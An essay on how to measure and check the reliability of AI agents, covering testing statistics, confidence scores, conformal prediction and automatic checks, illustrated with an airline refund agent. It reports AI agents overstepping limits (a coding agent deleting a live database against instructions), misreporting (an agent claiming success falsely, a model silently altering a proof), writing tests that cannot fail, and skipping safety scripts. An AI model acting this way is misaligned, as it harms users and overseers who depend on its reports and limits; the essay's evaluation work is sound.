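Raising the reliability to be shown from 99% to 99.9% takes ten times as much checking. If a clerk needs five minutes to check each refund, showing 99% reliability takes about 25 hours, and showing 99.9% takes about 250 hours.

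One failure in 299 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%, so the airline can no longer claim 99% reliability, even though the agent passed 99.7% of the tests. It can't restore the claim by adding tests until the total reaches 473, unless it planned to do so and allowed for the extra chance of passing. The same applies to restarting with fresh cases, because an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% has a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests by luck, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Fixing the agent after a failure and rerunning the same cases is even worse, because the fix may work only for those cases.

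The standard also rejects many good agents. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time fails half as often as the airline allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a failure. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. To approve good agents as well as reject bad ones, the airline should run more tests and allow a few failures.

Faulty answer keys badly distort test results at these levels. If 1% of the keys are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to fail about three of the 299 tests, and it has only a 5% chance of a clean result. This is a strong reason to have a person read every apparent failure.

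### Why repeated runs don't count as new tests

Five runs on each of 26 tasks make 130 runs. If the agent passed them all and the runs were independent tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%. But if the agent either always passes or always fails a given task, the four extra runs of each task add nothing, so there are effectively 26 tests and the upper bound is 10.9%. The correct bound is usually between these two, depending on how strongly results on the same task are correlated.

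Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that, across 75,000 graded trials of business tasks, a retry usually gave the same wrong answer and models from rival developers often failed the same task in the same way. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, and its conclusion that random variation doesn't explain unreliability goes too far, because in Microsoft's tests Kimi-K3 had mixed results across repeated runs on four tasks in five. The value of repeated runs therefore varies by model, and a tester can measure it by checking how often the runs agree.

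Running the agent repeatedly on the same refund shows whether it behaves the same way each time. To estimate the failure rate over all refunds, the airline needs to test the agent on different refunds. An agent could process one simple refund correctly 2,995 times and still mishandle every ticket with a stopover.

The cases should also resemble the real work. A random sample does this on average but can miss rare kinds of request. If the agent fails on all group bookings, and these make up one refund in 200, a random sample of 299 will contain none 22% of the time. The airline could add extra group bookings to the sample, then give them less weight when it calculates the overall failure rate.

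Rare and serious failures are the hardest to catch this way. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing on their dimensions could have revealed the weakness before release. Such testing might have revealed it if the tests included situations likely to lead an agent to delete data. But if an agent failed like this once in 1,000 ordinary runs, 130 independent runs would have only a 12% chance of showing the failure.

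### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers in other fields faced this problem long before language models existed. Aviation authorities aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

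In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined the ways around this calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli concluded that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing.

Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of the same program. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli rejected the assumption of independence as unproven, because different teams can make the same mistake on the same difficult input. Testing whether the versions fail together that rarely would take about as long as testing the whole system. Toloka's finding about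 rival models, if it holds up, suggests that a company using several language models should be just as cautious about assuming they fail independently.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about very high reliability in the same year. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such low failure rates are hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood argues that the reliability levels we can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

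A long record without failures is weak evidence of future reliability. Suppose an observer has no idea how often a system fails and treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. After watching it run for t hours without a failure, the observer should expect it to run for another s hours without one with probability t/(t + s). Without other evidence, a year with no failures therefore supports only a 50% chance that the next year will have none.

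Safety-critical industries rely partly on evidence about how software is designed and built. Aviation's software standard, for example, requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically and requires checks on how engineers developed it. Little of this carries over to a language model, whose behaviour comes from training and can vary between identical requests. If one failure in a million would be intolerable, a company can't establish an agent's safety through testing alone. It has to limit what the agent can do, for example by capping the refund it can issue.

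Even a modest claim about reliability needs a well-defined job. Rabanser and colleagues note that classical reliability engineering assumes a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that agents often have none of these. An agent that handles refunds for one class of ticket comes reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. A general assistant that may receive any request doesn't, and there is no set of requests from which to draw 299 fair tests.

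### When old evidence stops applying

The bound applies only to the system the airline tested and the kind of work in the test. Both can change after launch. A provider may update the model, an engineer may reword the instructions, or a supplier may change the format of a database's results. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a minor change to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour. They recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals and checking how any update affects reliability before it goes live.

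Newer models can be worse at a particular job. Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 passed fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 and was less reliable over repeated runs on the same business tasks, with the same tools, policies and visible settings. Toloka tested the two models at different times and couldn't rule out hidden changes by the provider, so the cause is uncertain. But a hidden change would matter to a customer as much as a change of model.

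Repeating all 2,995 tests after every small update would be expensive, but a short retest often misses small declines. If an update makes the agent fail one additional refund in a hundred, a retest of 59 new cases has only a 45% chance of including such a failure. A sensible compromise is to run a short test after minor changes and the full test after a change of model, with extra cases for whatever the update affects.

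A change in what users request can raise the failure rate as much as a change in the software. Suppose the agent gets 99.9% of simple refunds right but only 90% of group bookings, and group bookings are 1% of its work. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%. If a storm closes several airports and group bookings rise to 20% of requests, the same agent's failure rate goes up to 2.1%, ten times as high.

The airline can detect such a shift by having a clerk check a random sample of live refunds. If the clerk checks 100 a month, it would take three months to collect enough error-free cases to support a claim of 99% reliability, provided that the agent and its work stayed the same throughout. Few models go that long without an update, so the airline may never finish checking one version before the next replaces it.

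## Can a model signal which of its outputs need checking?

An airline that can't check every refund would like its clerk to read the ones most likely to be wrong. If the agent attaches a confidence score to each refund, the airline can accept those above a threshold and send the rest to the clerk. Statisticians call this selective prediction. If the agent handles N refunds, and the airline accepts C correct ones and E wrong ones without a check, then

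coverage = (C + E) / N

error rate among accepted outputs = E / (C + E)

Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 refunds wrong, and the airline picks a threshold that accepts 700, of which 14 are wrong. Coverage is 70%, the error rate among accepted refunds is 2%, and the 300 refunds left for the clerk contain the other 86 errors.

Good calibration isn't enough to show which outputs need checking. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that a constant prediction can be perfectly calibrated and still carry no information. For example, suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. A threshold of 90% or lower accepts all its refunds, and a higher one accepts none. The clerk might as well pick 300 refunds to check at random, which would leave about 70 errors among the accepted refunds instead of 14.

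An agent that reports 60% confidence in every correct refund and 50% in every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 55% still separates the correct refunds from the wrong ones perfectly. Sorting outputs this way depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones. A discrimination score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Asking the model how sure it is

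The simplest score is a number the model gives when asked. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long web-research tasks and expert exam questions. Five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, made up to 80 tool calls per run and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Discrimination averaged 0.85 after the last step, but it was no higher than 0.60 halfway through the run and still below 0.70 at the 90% point.

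The likely reason is that agents change approach during a run. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents explicitly changed approach in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. A rating given halfway often applied to a line of search the agent later dropped. On command-line coding tasks, where earlier actions leave lasting changes, agents changed approach less often, and halfway discrimination was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

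A discrimination of 0.85 still leaves many errors undetected. Li and colleagues flagged every finished run with stated confidence below 90%. This caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs were failures. Since about 62% of all runs failed, a little under half of all runs went unflagged, and about a third of those were wrong. If an airline's agent got 10% of refunds wrong and its confidence separated right refunds from wrong ones equally well, the airline could accept 77% of refunds unchecked with an error rate of about 3%. That is a useful reduction, but far from 99.9% reliability.

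The ratings were also much too high. Halfway through, they averaged 77%, but only 31% of those runs succeeded. An organisation can correct the ratings by checking how often past outputs at each rating were right, but the correction may need to differ by step. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 17 percentage points at the first step of a search task and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth step, which few runs reached. A single correction fitted to all steps fixed the average but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step.

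Training can improve a model's confidence ratings. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, when its confidence at each step matched whether the whole run succeeded. In recorded runs of text games, household tasks and online shopping, discrimination, which measures how well the ratings separate successful runs from failed ones, rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

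Some of that gain arises because long runs tend to fail. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, beating the trained agent in two of the three settings. After Hathidara removed the effect of both factors, the agent's confidence still scored between 0.63 and 0.81. In live tests, the trained agent's confidence at the first step indicated which tasks it would probably fail, but was less reliable at separating good and bad attempts at the same task. Such a signal is therefore better for routing difficult requests to a person than for catching an occasional failure by a usually successful agent.

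### Token probabilities and repeated samples

A model's token probabilities cost little extra to collect. One common summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote. Perplexity is 1 if every token has a probability of 1, and 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5.

Perplexity reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", even though both give the same answer. Perplexity can also be low for a wrong answer, as when an agent misreads a fare rule and then copies the mistake fluently. Training can reverse the signal. After Hathidara's training, a related measure of token uncertainty scored 0.40 on text games and 0.43 on shopping, so uncertainty was lower in the runs that failed. Many commercial models don't expose the token probabilities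 needed to calculate these measures.

Another option is to ask the same model to verify its answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions. Among the 80% of answers with the highest average token probabilities, 37% were wrong. When the 80% were chosen by the model's own verification instead, 27% were wrong. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the error rate fell only from 44% to 40%. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to approve it when checking its own answer.

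Agreement between repeated samples avoids the problem of wording. The harness runs the task several times, groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ

where qⱼ is the share of runs in group j. If six of eight runs give a refund of $350 and two give $400, H is 0.56. If all eight agree, H is zero. This table compares the signals at the end of the runs in Li and colleagues' study, using eight runs per task for agreement.

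| Discrimination | Stated confidence | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| BrowseComp, GLM-4.7 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Expert exam, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Expert exam, GLM-4.7 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Agreement did better on the exam, but it cost eight times as much computation and gave no warning until the runs had finished. It also misses any mistake that the model makes every time. If all eight runs treat the ticket as flexible, H is zero and the airline accepts a $400 refund. (Using the majority answer as the output is a separate technique, with the same weakness.)

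### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. To build one, researchers record the activations for many questions with known answers, then train the classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. A probe takes little enough compute to run at every step. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that activations can contain signs of an error that don't appear in the text. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) combines a confidence estimate from activations with a rule for deciding when abstaining is worth more than answering.

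Probes require access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have. They also have to work on the task they are used for. In a survey of 120 papers, Lin and colleagues found none that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict wrong actions in long tool-using runs. An airline would need to train and test its probe on its own refund cases.

### When a model declines to answer

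A model can also do the sorting itself by declining to answer. Whether it should depends on how much a wrong answer costs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score of 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and zero for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

The model should therefore answer only when p, its probability of being right, is above the threshold τ. At τ = 0.9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. Many tests don't penalize wrong answers, so τ is zero and every guess is worthwhile.

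AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise them. It has 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, which models answer once each without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its best-known figure is the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

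The rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half the model's answers are wrong.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together these give the approximate coverage and error rate for four models, if partial answers count as unanswered.

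| | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Coverage | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% | 48% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 58% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 65% | 83% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | about 57% | 79% | 91% | 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is slightly more likely than Opus 5.5 to guess when it can't answer a question correctly, but fewer of its answers are wrong because it can answer more questions correctly. Argon's answers need the least checking, but it leaves half the questions unanswered. Fable has the best net score, but that score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. A hospital or an airline would usually want a much higher threshold.

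The rate can change with the settings and the model version. At medium effort, Carbon's rate was 4% instead of 11%. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The test covers only the recall of single facts, so a low rate is weak evidence that an agent will notice a mistake in a chain of tool calls. An agent that has misread a ticket, for example, may have no gap in its knowledge to admit.

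### Passing confidence along a chain

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong confidence in the result, even when the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so a confidence of 50% in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead needs heads and the second needs tails, each step still has a 50% chance and multiplying still gives 25%, but the task never succeeds.

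For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. The possible range widens quickly as steps are added. Take 20 steps, each with a 95% success rate. If the errors always fall in the same runs, 95% of runs have no error. If they are independent, 36% do. If no run ever has more than one error, the errors are spread over 20 × 5% = 100% of the runs, and every run fails. High confidence in each step is compatible with all three.

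Multiplying the figures for each step works if each figure is the chance that the step succeeds given that every earlier step did. In tests on simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that multiplying ordinary step accuracies underestimated how often agents completed a long series of steps without an error, because errors clustered in the same runs.

A model's confidence in a step also doesn't measure whether the step's inputs are correct. The refund agent can be 99% sure, and right, that a flexible $400 ticket earns a $400 refund, even if the ticket it is handling isn't flexible. If it was only 80% sure of the ticket type, that uncertainty should be kept with the refund amount, but harnesses can lose it. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent may save an uncertain fact to memory and later retrieve it without any record of the uncertainty.

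*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) summarises a run by the agent's confidence at the last step, its lowest confidence at any step, or its average confidence across steps. In Li and colleagues' tests, neither the lowest nor the average worked better than the last. For research tasks like theirs, the best available approach is to ask the agent how confident it is in the whole result once it has finished. They also found that restarting runs that ended with low confidence produced more correct answers, for a similar number of steps, than making the agent stop and rethink whenever its confidence dipped during the run.

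### What conformal methods guarantee

None of these scores guarantees a particular error rate. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee by returning a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The airline could start with 99 past refunds with known correct amounts. It uses the agent to score how implausible each correct amount is, and takes the 90th smallest score as its cut-off. For a new refund, it keeps the set of candidate amounts that score no higher than the cut-off. If the new refund comes from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its correct amount is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the set contains that amount at least 90% of the time. The airline could accept the amount when the set holds only one, and leave the decision to the clerk when it holds several.

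The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the sets are then larger and more cases go to the clerk. It limits the error rate across all the sets, so the rate among accepted refunds can be higher. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets hold a single amount, and those refunds are accepted. A 90% guarantee allows about 100 of the 1,000 sets to miss the correct amount. If all the misses are among those 500, a fifth of the accepted refunds are wrong.

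An airline can instead choose a threshold that accepts as many outputs as possible while keeping the error rate among them within a set limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) treats this as the central problem. The share of outputs that can be accepted depends on the signal used. With the small Qwen model on science questions, a 10% error limit allowed 46% of answers to be accepted using self-verification, but less than 1% using average token probability.

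*From Debate to Decision* (2026) acknowledges two further limits. The guarantee is an average, so it could still hold if the sets were right for every simple refund and wrong for every group booking, as long as group bookings made up no more than a tenth of cases. It also assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new model version or a storm that changes the mix of requests can break that assumption.

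The steps in a chain also violate this assumption, because each one depends on what the agent did before. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into logical formulas one step at a time, therefore treats each whole sequence as a single case. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) applies conformal methods to written reasoning and judges each step together with the steps it relies on. An airline could likewise calibrate on complete refunds, though it would need new examples after each change to the agent.

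*From Debate to Decision* applies the method to groups of models that discuss a question before the system answers or escalates it. Three models debating for four rounds need 12 model calls per question. The guarantee holds only if the stopping round is fixed in advance, so it doesn't apply when a user stops the debate whenever the models seem to agree.

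## Which automatic checks catch errors, and what do they miss?

A confidence score comes from the model that did the work. An automatic check tests the work itself, so it can reject a $400 refund however confident the agent was. Suppose a share e of an agent's outputs is wrong, and a check catches a share d of the wrong ones but also rejects a share f of the good ones. The residual error, meaning the share of accepted outputs that are still wrong, is

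residual error = e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

If 100 of 1,000 refunds are wrong (e = 10%), a check that stops 80% of wrong refunds (d) and 5% of good ones (f) will stop 80 wrong refunds and 45 of the 900 good ones. A clerk has to deal with those 125. The check accepts the other 875, of which 20, or about 2.3%, are wrong. The table gives this residual error for other values of e and d, with f still at 5%.

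| Outputs wrong before the check | Check catches 50% | Catches 80% | Catches 95% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 8.3% | 2.2% | 0.45% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.58% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.53% | 0.21% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

False rejections barely affect the error rate among results that pass the check, but they create extra work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 refunds are wrong. A check that catches 80% of wrong refunds and rejects 5% of good ones would stop 8 wrong refunds and about 50 good ones, so about six in seven rejections would be false.

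Few organisations know d and f for their own checks. One way to measure them is to plant errors, which Microsoft (2026) recommends for scripts that look for unused code. The tester adds a component that the program never uses and checks that the script reports it. The tester then adds a component that only looks unused, because the program loads it while running, and checks that the script does not report it. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and there need to be enough of them. By the rule of three, a check that catches all of 60 planted errors could still miss 5% of errors like them.

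### Formal proof

The strongest automatic check is a formal proof, which is written as code and verified by a program called a proof assistant. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small core called the kernel accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first, so a model that gets nine proofs in ten wrong is still useful if Lean rejects those nine.

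In December 2026, Anthropic released a paper and a Lean proof by an internal Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on such a space, roughly a rule for moving its points, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace, which proved that the answer is no.

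Lean's kernel checks the proof, but not whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In the 1980s, mathematicians had already found counterexamples like Claude's on Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. A Lean file about Banach spaces could therefore have passed the kernel and proved nothing new. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. When the auditors deleted "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof no longer passed. They then ran the original through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it.

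Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives an example of a misstated theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but a misstatement that happens to be true and easy to prove is more dangerous.

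The Lean statement of Fermat's theorem is two lines long, so a reader can find the slip in it, but other statements are much longer. Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. Lean code can also prove something other than a paper's main theorem. OpenAI released several hundred AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

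A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the written argument beside it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when it is really (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the right factors without mentioning the change and produced a valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. They don't say that OpenAI's paper is wrong. The Lean proof is enough for someone who needs only the theorem, but anyone who uses an intermediate result from the paper has to check it separately.

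The checker can also have bugs. The July release notes for Lean (2026) describe a flaw that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. According to an article quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had used the flaw to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving the report. A second checker, nanoda, didn't share the flaw, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit separate bugs in both checkers. The September notes for Lean (2026) list three more kernel flaws, all found through AI adversarial testing. These flaws matter most when a person or model is trying to get a false proof accepted.

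Formal proof has limited use at an airline. Engineers could prove that a refund program never pays out more than the fare, but not that a passenger's email was a request to cancel.

### Comparing the final state with the required one

When there is no theorem to prove, a program can compare the state the agent left with what the task required. ThinkingBox, which Li and colleagues used to test business agents, does this with a series of yes-or-no checks that must all pass. The agent may reach the result by any method, but it fails if it changes the wrong customer's record.

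To catch some errors, an automatic check must compare a stored value's data type as well as its wording. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes an agent that had to turn off an automatic reply. The agent sent the setting as the text "False" instead of the logical value False. Software often treats any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success, quoting the stored value and the time of the update as evidence.

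Checking a description of the work catches fewer errors than checking the work itself. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.5-Plus do the same tasks in two ways, once by changing real records and once by only writing out what the changes would be. Both models scored higher on the written version, where failed writes, missing files and side effects don't show up.

A state comparison doesn't check how the agent reached the final state or what it told the customer. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a program compares the final database with the result of replaying the correct actions, but checks the agent's statements in only seven tasks. If an agent refunded the right $350 but told the passenger that the money would arrive tomorrow when it would take two weeks, the database comparison would miss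 the error.

The larger problem is that the program must be given the required state. Testers can supply it because they wrote the task or have an old case with a known answer. An airline handling a new refund doesn't have the correct record, and if it did, it wouldn't need the agent. In live use, the program can still make partial comparisons, such as confirming that exactly one booking changed and that the amount in the agent's message matches the amount in the database. These would catch a refund that the agent reported but never made, but they would miss the mistaken $400 refund, because the message and the database agree.

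### Executable tests

An executable test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones, so a tester doesn't need to know what the finished code should look like. Such tests can catch errors that a reader would miss. *RefactorAssist and the Refactoring Reliability Gap* (2026) reports on a study by Cordeiro, Noei and Zou of how language models refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. The study used 10,000 pairs of methods and tests from ten open-source Java projects. About a quarter of the models' refactorings failed the tests, even though the code looked clean.

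Passing tests is a lower standard than being fit to use. METR, whose time horizons rely on automatic scoring, compared the two standards in 2025 and 2026. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

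Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main functionality that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average for each issue, so the agent's unfinished work was still useful.

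METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and a model passes an issue if its code passes the issue's tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. To allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR also showed them human patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR divided every approval rate by 68%.

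After that adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches only had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. The tests rarely rejected a valid fix. When maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found a valid fix for only one issue. In the formula, f was low, but d was also low by the maintainers' standard.

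These models are now old, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable code. The maintainers also reviewed the code without the automatic tests and style checks they would normally have. The results are therefore a poor estimate of agents' ability in late 2026, but still good evidence that a test suite measures only part of what users need.

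Agents increasingly write the tests as well, and some of those tests may be unable to fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes by coding agents that were meant to make programs faster. For most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence of an improvement. Closer testing of 30 merged fixes found that eight made the program slower at one of three workload sizes, and fourteen changed what the program did in ways their descriptions didn't mention.

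*SWE Atlas* (2026) identifies empty tests by running the agent's tests twice, first on working code and then with the relevant code replaced by a stub that does nothing. The tests count only if they pass the first time and fail the second. This applies the planted-error method to the tests themselves. Tests that meet this condition can detect missing code, but they could still miss a subtle fault.

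### Rules and schemas

A rule check compares a proposed action with conditions written in advance. A schema is a set of rules about form, such as which fields a record must have and what type of value goes in each. A schema that required a logical value would have stopped the "False" mistake before it reached the database.

Such checks take little enough computation to run before every action. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, agents can only propose a tool call. A program makes the change only after confirming that the agent has the right to use that tool and that the call's details are allowed. Checking first matters because these agents cannot undo a change.

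Rules can also improve the work when the model gets another try. *Managing the Stochastic* (2025) pairs each piece of generated code with a guard function, a fixed program that tests the output before the work continues. On three coding tasks, this raised success rates by up to 66 percentage points, the best result among 13 small models, and used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computing. The gains apply to models that could follow instructions well enough.

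A rule proves only that the output meets the condition as written. Capping the refund at the fare would not catch the misread ticket, but a rule that looked up the ticket type in the booking record and recomputed the refund would, because it doesn't rely on the agent's reading of the record. It would still miss a wrong ticket type in the record itself.

Rules also work only if the agent can't skip them. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (2026), one developer's account of trying to control coding agents, describes safety scripts that the agents were supposed to install themselves. The agents that most needed the scripts were the least likely to install them, since doing so didn't help with their task. Each later fix solved one problem and created another. An airline would do better to put the refund rule in the payment system, which every request has to pass through.

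### Sources and citations

Many outputs, such as research summaries and legal memos, can't be tested by running them, but they do cite sources. The easiest check is to have a program look up each source, which catches invented references. A program can also search the source for the quoted words. Checking whether the source supports the claim is harder and usually takes a person or another model.

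Even a genuine source that supports the sentence may not apply to the case. If a passenger's ticket isn't flexible, the refund agent could still quote the airline's rule for flexible tickets word for word, link to the right page, and pass every citation check. These checks also can't detect that the agent left out a source it should have cited, such as a later rule that replaced the one it quoted.

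A correct proof can also have poor citations. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's first impressions of OpenAI's AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the citations "often irrelevant and confusing" and complained that the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why it applied. Almost nobody had yet understood the proof, but it had a Lean certificate. Readers can rely on Lean to know whether the theorem is true, but they have only the citations to trace where the ideas came from.

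### Scoring each step

A step scorer, usually a language model, marks each step of written working as right or wrong. It can find a mistake early, show where it is, and catch a right answer that came from faulty working.

False alarms add up over a long task. If a scorer wrongly flags 2% of good steps as errors, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64% of flawless 50-step solutions. To keep that share to no more than 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one good step in a thousand. A scorer that seems accurate on single steps can therefore be useless as a pass-or-fail check on the whole task, though it may still help a reviewer decide where to look first.

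The scorer can miss an error if it isn't given the information needed to find it. Given only the step "flexible ticket, $400 fare, so the refund is $400", it should mark the step correct. It needs the booking as well to find the error. The scorer can also miss a step the agent leaves out, such as checking who is asking for the money, because there is no line to mark.

### Another model as judge

Developers use a model judge where no other check fits, because it can assess almost anything, including tone, completeness and the fairness of a summary. It is also the least dependable of these checks. For example, GPT 5.4's ratings of edited documents explained at most a quarter of the variation in the scores that Laban and colleagues computed, a correlation of no more than about 0.5. A judge that weak might rank a badly damaged ledger below an intact one, but it is not reliable enough to find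 one altered amount.

Model judges also have known biases. They tend to favour longer answers, whichever answer they read first, and writing that resembles their own. A tester can expose the order bias by swapping the answers and checking whether the verdict changes. The other two are harder to remove, partly because a longer answer is sometimes better.

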